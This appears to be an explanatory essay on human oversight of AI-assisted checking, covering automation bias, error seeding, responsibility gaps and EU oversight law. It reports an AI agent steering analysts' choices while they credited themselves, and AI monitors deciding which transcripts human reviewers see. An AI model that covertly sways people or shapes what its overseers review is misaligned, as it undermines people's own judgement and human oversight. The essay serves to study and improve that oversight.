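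An AI can also sway people's judgement without making a mistake. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professionals who analyse cause and effect in data. Each used an AI agent to estimate the benefit of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended extending or ending the programme. The analysis required four choices, each between two defensible options. One choice, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

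For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

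The agent's preference about the final recommendation, also set by coin flip, had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. However, the agent's positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A reviewer who examines only the last step of an analysis may therefore be approving a result that earlier steps have largely settled.

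KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) further explains how this happened. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already chosen a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

Both options were defensible, so choosing the agent's was not an error, and the trial can't show how often these analysts would have accepted a wrong answer. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and the researchers had told the agent to take sides. An agent without those instructions still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so in ordinary use an agent might push every analyst in the same direction.

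### Ignoring the AI is no better

The European Commission's study of recruiters and bankers shows a different failure. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one that its designers had made fair.

EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy-design group, summarised the result as overseers largely ignoring the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Both can be true if overseers gave the two systems equally little attention. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

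These professionals were fairly independent of the AI, but their own biases kept them from being good overseers. An organisation therefore needs to know how much less often its reviewers agree with the AI when the AI is wrong than when it is right, as well as how often they agree overall. Suppose one reviewer accepts 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while another accepts 70% of each. If the AI is usually right, the second reviewer overrules it far more often, but her decisions are no better than overruling 30% of cases at random.

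### Rare faults, short time and fading skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of factories and power plants automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to monitor the machine. She cited research showing that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't monitor it effectively for more than about half an hour.

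Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed this in 2013 by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. A person reviewing an accurate AI also sees few errors. If the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

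Time pressure makes review worse. In a 2015 pilot study, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists report abdominal scans at their normal speed and then at about twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 cases to 16 in 60. An employer who counts finished cases will tend to reward the faster reader. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a related problem among 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to break the task into parts and examine the agent's work.

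Bainbridge also argued that skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who steps in only when the machine fails will be out of practice just when the task is hardest. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

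This may not be a loss of skill. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the ability. Doctors who were used to a system that marked growths for them might have searched less actively when it was off. That would be just as bad for the patients but would need a different remedy.

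### Choosing what the reviewer sees

Even a careful, skilled and unhurried reviewer can judge only the evidence she is shown. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how Anthropic checks the work of its own AI agents. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful. After automated filtering, people read about 50 of them, with summaries written by AI. However well they judge those 50, AI systems have chosen which transcripts they see, and the summaries may influence how they read them.

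A reviewer with access to all the evidence also has to know which piece would reveal the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents. They tested the agents' work and looked through the results, but none of these checks yielded the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their success in finding defects varied greatly from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. A log showing that a reviewer opened the file, ran three tests and spent ten minutes on it is therefore weak evidence that she checked the right thing. The owner of the standard can write down what evidence the reviewer must have seen for each kind of verdict. For a weld, that might be the original X-ray and the gauge reading, not the AI's report of them.

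### Why an organisation might want a worse AI

A reviewer can also reasonably pay less attention when the machine is good. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) work out the consequences in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority.

An organisation first decides whether an employee or an AI has the final say. The employee then decides how hard to investigate. Whichever of the two lacks authority can report what they have learned, and the other chooses an option. The organisation's favourite option is worth *B* to the organisation and β*b* to the employee. The employee's favourite is worth *b* to her and α*B* to the organisation, where α and β are both less than 1. A neutral option is worth nothing to either, and the rest are bad enough that nobody would choose without information.

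The employee learns which option is which with probability *e*. Raising *e* takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. The AI learns the same thing with probability *E*, without effort.

If the employee has authority, she picks her own favourite when she has learned the options. Otherwise she accepts the AI's recommendation, if it has one. The organisation can expect

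*e* × α*B* + (1 − *e*) × *E* × *B*.

If the AI has authority, it picks the organisation's favourite whenever it has learned the options, and the employee's work matters only when it hasn't:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*.

The employee keeps investigating until the burden of more effort would outweigh the benefit. The benefit per unit of effort *e* is *b*(1 − β*E*) if she has authority and *b*(1 − *E*) if the AI does. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when the decision is hers. In both cases she works less as the AI gets better, because the AI is more likely to make her effort unnecessary.

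Here is an invented example, with *B* = 1, *b* = 0.8, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, where the cost of effort is half the square of *e*:

| AI's chance of learning the options | Employee's effort if she decides | Employee's effort if the AI decides | Organisation's result if she decides | Organisation's result if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
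| 60% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

With the 30% AI, the organisation does slightly worse than with no AI at all, even when the employee decides, because she loses more effort than the AI makes up for. With the 60% AI, it should give her the authority, although she has her own preferences and the AI does not. Only above 87.5% should the AI decide. (These figures come directly from the formulas above. A simplified condition in the paper has the ratio of the two effort levels upside down.)

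Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, so that the employee keeps investigating. It may even prefer an "antagonistic AI", biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that she works hard to find a better one before the AI's choice takes effect.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- Investigating is costly to the employee, and she responds strongly to the chance that the AI will make it unnecessary.
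- She knows how reliable the AI is.
- She cares about the outcome, and her preferences are fairly close to the organisation's. If α is no higher than *E*, the AI should always decide.
- The organisation influences her effort only through who decides and how good the AI is, not through pay or inspection of her work.
- Both sides can verify each other's reports.
- In the basic model, the AI either finds the right option or makes no recommendation.

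The last assumption fits checking work badly, because an AI that misses a cancer usually reports "normal", which looks the same as a correct report. The employee in the model also has no automation bias, since she never trusts the AI more than she should, so the model explains why people stop investigating but not why a radiologist who has looked at an image accepts a wrong rating. Making an AI worse at finding cancers to keep doctors alert would also be hard to justify to the women whose cancers it then missed, and organisations have better ways to give reviewers a reason to look.

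### Changing the order of review

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer record a judgement before she sees the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that shows reviewers the AI's evaluation only after they have completed their own. The tool displays the two side by side, highlights the differences, and includes excerpts from the document as evidence.

The evidence on this remedy is mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have become anchored on their own answers instead. In the farming trial, most people who had already taken a side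 still switched.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. A manager who chooses review software by asking its users may therefore choose a design that does less to reduce reliance on wrong advice.

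When reviewers judge first, the organisation can also see what the AI's answer changed. Suppose reviewers change their minds in 50 of 1,000 cases after seeing it, 35 times from wrong to right and 15 times from right to wrong. Seeing the answer produced a net gain of 20 correct verdicts. If more changes were from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the organisation should keep the first judgements and send disagreements to a third person, much as ScreenTrustCAD did. The drawback of judging first is that somebody has to make a full judgement on every case.

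The other option is to show evidence without a verdict. For the staircase, an AI could report an average of 60 lux and a dark corner at the top, and leave out "pass". *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested giving people evidence for and against each possibility instead of a recommendation. Their decisions did not improve significantly, and they made little use of the evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways to help people judge an AI that they knew was usually right. None had an overall advantage, although showing arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong. I would still leave out the verdict when the standard contains a word like "adequate", because the AI's verdict would be an interpretation that nobody has approved. But an organisation should not count on leaving it out to make reviewers more accurate.

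*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI. Many systems prompt only those who disagree, which makes agreeing quicker. A written reason is weak evidence of independence, though, since most of the analysts in the farming trial presented the agent's arguments as their own.

### Fewer cases and regular practice

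Suppose reviewers have 100 hours for 10,000 cases, the AI has got 200 of them wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. The reviewers can either look at every case for 36 seconds or properly check 2,000. A random 2,000 would contain about 40 errors, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors with a proper check would find 32. The quick look at every case is better only if it catches more than 16% of the 200 errors. If the organisation can choose 2,000 cases that contain half of the errors, the proper check finds 80, and the quick look has to catch more than 40% to do better.

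A limit on caseload also makes the record more accurate. When reviewers take a quick look at every case, 10,000 verdicts carry a human signature although nobody had time to check them. A limit forces the organisation to admit that people did not review 8,000 of the cases, and to decide whether to release those on the AI's verdict alone. I think it is usually better to debate that decision openly.

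Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent loss of skill. In the colonoscopy study, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, but they found fewer adenomas. If AI caused the decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may work better when people learn soon afterwards what they missed.

The choice of skills to practise also matters. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The equivalent for inspectors would be to practise planning an inspection and deciding what evidence is missing, as well as reading prepared images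 with the AI's marks hidden.

### Seeding errors

None of these remedies shows an organisation whether its own reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. It can test this by seeding errors, which means placing known faults among real cases. Airports have done this for years, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether she caught them. In AI-assisted checking, the organisation takes cases whose answers it knows, attaches a wrong AI finding to each, and mixes them into the reviewers' work. Somebody has to keep a list of the seeded cases and remove them before any verdict takes effect.

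Seeding also addresses the problem of reviewer effort in Athey and colleagues' model. It gives reviewers more reason to investigate because they see more errors, without making the AI any worse on real cases.

Suppose reviewers catch 62 of 100 seeded errors, a catch rate of 62% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 72%. If the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 real cases and reviewers catch them at the same rate, about 76 will get through. Given the confidence interval, that number could be anywhere from 56 to 96. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side would take about 360 seeded errors.

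In practice, nobody knows the total number of errors the AI made, but the organisation can estimate it from the real errors its reviewers caught. If they caught 124 and the catch rate is 62%, the total is about 200. The number of missed errors is then more uncertain, because the catch rate affects both the estimated total and the share missed. If the true rate is 72%, 124 caught errors imply 48 missed ones, and if it is 52%, they imply 114.

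All of this assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. They are often easier, because people tend to plant mistakes they can think of. Suppose only half of the AI's 200 errors resemble the seeded ones, and the other half are subtler, so reviewers catch just 20% of them. Reviewers then miss 38 of the errors that resemble the seeds and 80 of the subtler ones, for a total of 118 instead of 76. The best source of realistic seeds is the AI's own past mistakes, particularly those discovered because they later caused harm. Mistakes that reviewers caught at the time make poor seeds, because reviewers have already shown they can catch them.

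The number of seeds also matters. One hundred seeds among 10,000 cases raise the error rate from 2% to about 3%, which probably doesn't change how people work. But people do work differently in a test session where half the cases are faulty. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists' miss rate in such a session was less than half their rate in normal work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to study how high prevalence affects radiologists' reading. An organisation that wants to know how its reviewers perform in normal work has to spread the seeds thinly over months.

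Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors, for example because they come from an older camera or a colleague saw the same one last week. They may protect their scores by rejecting anything doubtful, since someone who rejects every case catches every seeded error. The organisation should therefore also plant cases in which the AI's finding is correct, and count how many of those the reviewers reject.

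Single seeded cases can't test whether reviewers would notice a fault that is visible only across many cases. At the packaging site, each classification looked reasonable, so reviewers who checked every one carefully might still have approved them all. To test for this, the organisation would have to plant the same slight underrating in dozens of cases from one site and see whether anyone asks about it.

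## Assigning legal and moral responsibility

A reviewer who catches 62 of 100 seeded errors signs off on the other 38. If those errors had been real and one had injured somebody, her signature would make her easy to identify, but whether she deserved blame would depend on what she could have known and done before she signed.

Suppose a certification body uses AI to read X-rays of the test pieces that welders make to earn a certificate. The AI misses a crack, an officer signs the certificate, and a year later a walkway that the welder built collapses on a man underneath. When he asks who is responsible, he could mean any of four things:

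- who has to explain the decision to him
- who deserves blame for it
- who has to pay him compensation
- who had the power to prevent the accident

Different people and organizations may be responsible for an accident in different ways. The officer can explain what she signed. The developer may deserve the blame if it knew that the AI missed fine cracks and told nobody. The certification body's insurer may have to pay. The manager who bought the AI could have prevented the accident by testing it first.

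*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides responsibility into four kinds. The first is *culpability*, which means deserving blame. The second is a person's ordinary duty to explain her reasons, and the third is a public body's duty to explain its actions to citizens. The fourth, *active responsibility*, is the duty to look out for harm and prevent it. People can fulfil this duty only if they know they have it and are able and motivated to act on it. Compensation differs from all four, because an insurer can owe money without having done anything wrong.

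### What a signature has to involve

A signature makes the officer answerable because it identifies her, but being identified is not enough to make her blameworthy. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule them, and a real intention to protect the people affected.

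Staff can have a way to intervene without being free to use it, and the two are easy to confuse. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory stop a wrong notice, but their targets rewarded the number of notices sent.

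By these conditions, the welding officer deserves blame for the missed crack only if she had the original X-ray, the training to read it, enough time, and the freedom to refuse without punishment. If she had none of these, she may still deserve some blame for knowingly signing a false statement that she had checked the weld. That is a different fault from missing a crack, and her employer shares it if she would have lost her job for refusing to sign.

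### The responsibility gap

An influential argument from 2004 concludes that sometimes nobody deserves the blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that tells the operator what it will do. The operator answers for it while it behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
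3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither therefore has enough control to be fairly held responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A lift that learns from traffic in an office tower fits neither case. If it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and she misses an important meeting, the manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

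Another of Matthias's examples of checking work is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places that have no senior pathologist. Its developers have made misses very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias considers having an expert confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because a place with an expert would not need the machine. That reasoning applies to a remote clinic, but not to a hospital that has pathologists and would like to employ fewer.

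The third step applies poorly to many checking systems, because they do not learn in use. The draft European rules for medicines manufacture, for example, would allow only frozen models in critical work. But nobody can predict every output of a large frozen model either, so the argument can still hold for models that do not learn in use.

Matthias's argument is weakest in a footnote, where he says that statistical predictions are no use in assigning responsibility because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. They offer no such guarantee, but people can use them to see what error rate they are accepting. A manager who releases an AI that misses 5 faults in every 1,000 items doesn't know which five it will miss, but she knows there will be about five and can be asked why she accepted that number. Matthias's own example supports this, since he writes that the programmer of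 the cancer system correctly decided to shift its errors towards false alarms. A patient who suffers a false alarm can ask the programmer to defend that decision.

The argument that nobody deserves blame is stronger for errors that careful testing would not have revealed than for errors within the tested rate. Losses that are nobody's fault already happen without AI. Matthias points out that if a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. Taxes and insurance can spread such costs, so an injured person can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

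Large organisations produced gaps in responsibility long before machine learning. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm and each has a reasonable excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry less about finding someone to punish than about excuses becoming routine, because people who can always say they could not have known about a problem have less reason to look for it.

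### Control without a verdict on each case

Meaningful human control is an attempt to say how people can remain responsible for a machine that acts without them. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, adapted from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions:

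- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and would behave differently if those reasons or the relevant facts were different.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The AI at the packaging site failed the first condition because it responded to words such as "sterile" rather than to how serious a deviation was.

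It probably also failed the second condition, tracing, even though a person had approved every rating. Tracing requires one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, and at this site the two seem to have been in different organisations. Someone at the developer presumably knew what kind of site the training data came from, but may not have felt responsible for how a packaging site used the tool. The quality team knew it was responsible but apparently did not know about the data.

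Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. The relevant person can be a designer, a manager or an official who set the rules, as long as the system keeps responding to the right reasons. This is a stricter form of the weak version of the proposal. It rules out a manager who signs a specification she doesn't understand and a developer who treats every use of its product as the customer's responsibility.

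The conditions don't specify whose reasons the system should track. A contractor wants welds passed quickly, while the people who will walk under them want any cracks found. An inspection system that tracked the contractor's reasons could satisfy both conditions and still be dangerous. Somebody has to settle that conflict in the standard before anyone can say whether the AI is under the right control.

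### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, the public and the press often look first at whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to crush in a collision to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had little control over the technological system takes the blame, which protects the system.

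One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to it, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Nothing in the room showed that a worker had left a valve in the wrong position two days earlier, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

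The operators made mistakes, which Elish does not deny. But the investigation should not stop there, because new operators in the same control room could have misread the same instruments.

The fatal Uber crash in 2018 is a harder case. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, which was a serious failure even though people are bad at sustaining the kind of attention the job required. Investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers watched the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but she had not designed the car or the job, and she was the only one who faced a criminal penalty.

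An organisation that wants to avoid this should examine the system as well as the reviewer when it investigates an error. If the welding officer missed a crack, investigators should find out how many files she had that day, what the AI showed her, and what happened to the last person who refused to sign.

### Companies that answer for their machines

Institutions have long been responsible for their automatic equipment. No clerk approves each withdrawal from a cash machine, but the bank still has to correct the error if the machine takes money from the wrong account. This counts against the argument, made by some defenders of the strong version, that nobody is responsible unless a person decides each case.

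In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. This contradicted another page of the site, and the airline refused his claim. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal described this as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

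The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. But the tribunal did not need to identify an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer or understand how the chatbot worked.

European law on defective products is moving the same way. A revised directive, due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. For injuries, this answers much of Matthias's worry about compensation in the lift case, but the directive would not compensate an executive who only missed a meeting.

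Compensation does not require a human verdict in each case, and explanation mostly does not either, because an organisation can keep records and appoint someone to explain them. The argument for human verdicts is stronger for blame and prevention. A company that pays for its errors may treat the payments as a cost of business, especially if few people notice the errors or bother to claim. Few customers would go to a tribunal over C$650. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the hope that new liability rules can close the responsibility gap without changing how people understand their duties.

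A named person with a reason to refuse approval can help, as the Qualified Person does in medicines manufacture, but that person need not approve every item. A manager who must approve the AI before it goes into use, and again whenever it changes, can do more to prevent a systematic error than an officer who signs 200 certificates a day.

### The EU's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to

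- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. In general, it does not require a person to approve each output, so an AI that decides alone under supervision could comply. The requirement about automation bias is also modest because it only concerns awareness, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it.

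The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An invented example shows why this might be sensible. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted. It recognises 9 of them but also wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, or about 100 people, so more than nine in ten matches are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the wrong matches leaves 10 innocent people at risk of arrest. A second reviewer with the same skill reduces that to one, if their errors are independent. The word "separately" is important because the number could stay close to 10 if the second reviewer can see that the first has confirmed the match, or if the same lookalikes fool both of them.

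The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match can do the most harm in these areas.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

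Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It covers only decisions about people, so it can apply to a welder's certificate but not to the inspection of a weld. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. These exceptions are narrower for health data. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Because of these exceptions, Article 22 is closer to the weak version with an appeal than to a rule that a person must decide every case.

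European data protection authorities have said that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign the machine's decisions as a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the lender had made the decision. The national court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract.

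The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank might not have one to give. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. It also puts the distinction between formal and real authority in legal terms, because the banks had the formal right to decide but the score largely determined what they did.

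The ruling concerned two separate companies, and it is less clear how far it applies when one organisation both runs the AI and employs the person who signs. A certification body would still be unwise to rely on the signature alone if its officers follow an AI's score almost every time.

Frequent agreement with an AI system is poor evidence by itself that reviewers aren't using their own judgement, because good reviewers also agree with a system that is usually right. The European Union's report cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they used their own judgement.

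### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of these defined the word precisely.

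Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight. Second, promising human oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe enough to use, and then shifts the blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits.

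Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had done careless work, but the chief and the companies had given them a tool with that error rate.

In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change one.

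Green would put the burden on the agency that wants the algorithm. Before using it, the agency would have to explain in writing why it is appropriate at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate they were. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
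|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mostly or entirely the algorithm | People, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People alone |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they work well together. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

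One possible reply from defenders of human oversight is that Green's conclusion is too broad. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein agrees that studies consistently fail to show that oversight improves a system's performance, but objects to treating oversight as one thing. Under the law, the overseer may be the final decision-maker, the operator of a system, or one input in a supply chain, and each role gives the overseer a different relationship to the organisation and a different share of the liability. A finding about judges who see risk scores may therefore be weak evidence about radiologists or content moderators.

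The Swedish breast-screening trial also shows that letting people make the final decision can work well. This does little to undermine Green's argument, because Green objects to assuming that oversight works without testing it, and would accept an arrangement that had passed such a trial.

A more serious objection is that public approval can also become a rubber stamp. A council that approves a long technical report in one evening has no more real authority than an officer who signs 200 certificates a day, and its approval makes a bad system seem more legitimate. Green's method does give critics time to read the report, because approval happens once, in public, and before anyone has been harmed. But it needs a way to reconsider the approval when a system performs worse than promised.

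Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The criticism therefore applies to the strong version of the proposal. The remedy is a form of the weak version, with more evidence and more democratic control over the design.

### Who answers for a welder's certificate

A certification body can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong by checking that each decision belongs to someone with the means to make it properly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it and being able to intervene, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Someone with only some of these abilities is not in control. For example, when England's exam regulator used an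 algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

For the welding certificate, the allocation could look like this:

| Decision | Who holds it | Powers and information the holder needs | Who pays for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which flaws fail a test weld, and the pass mark | The scheme's owner | Power to change the standard; past cases, and the harm each type of error does | Welders wrongly refused and people near bad welds, unless the law gives them a claim |
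| Whether the AI is fit for this work | A named manager at the certification body | Power to reject or withdraw it; the developer's record of its choices, and tests on the body's own X-rays | The body, which may recover money from the developer |
| What a test weld shows | An examiner, using the AI's reading | Power to correct the reading or order another X-ray; the original image and the AI's probability | The body, if the error leads to a wrong verdict |
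| Whether to certify the welder | An officer who did not examine her | Power to refuse without penalty; the whole file and time to read it | The body and its insurer, if the law finds them liable |
| Whether to change the verdict on appeal | Someone not involved before | Power to reverse it by a fixed date; the full record and the welder's own account | The welder, in lost work, until the body compensates her |
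| Whether to suspend the AI | Any examiner may stop it; the manager decides when to restart | Power to stop it at once; results compared across sites and months | The body, for delays and repeated checks |

The last column depends on national law and contracts, and the injured person bears the harm first in any case. The body should therefore agree with its insurer and the developer, before the AI is in use, on who will pay for which errors. A developer that accepts no liability in its contract has little financial reason to disclose the AI's weaknesses.

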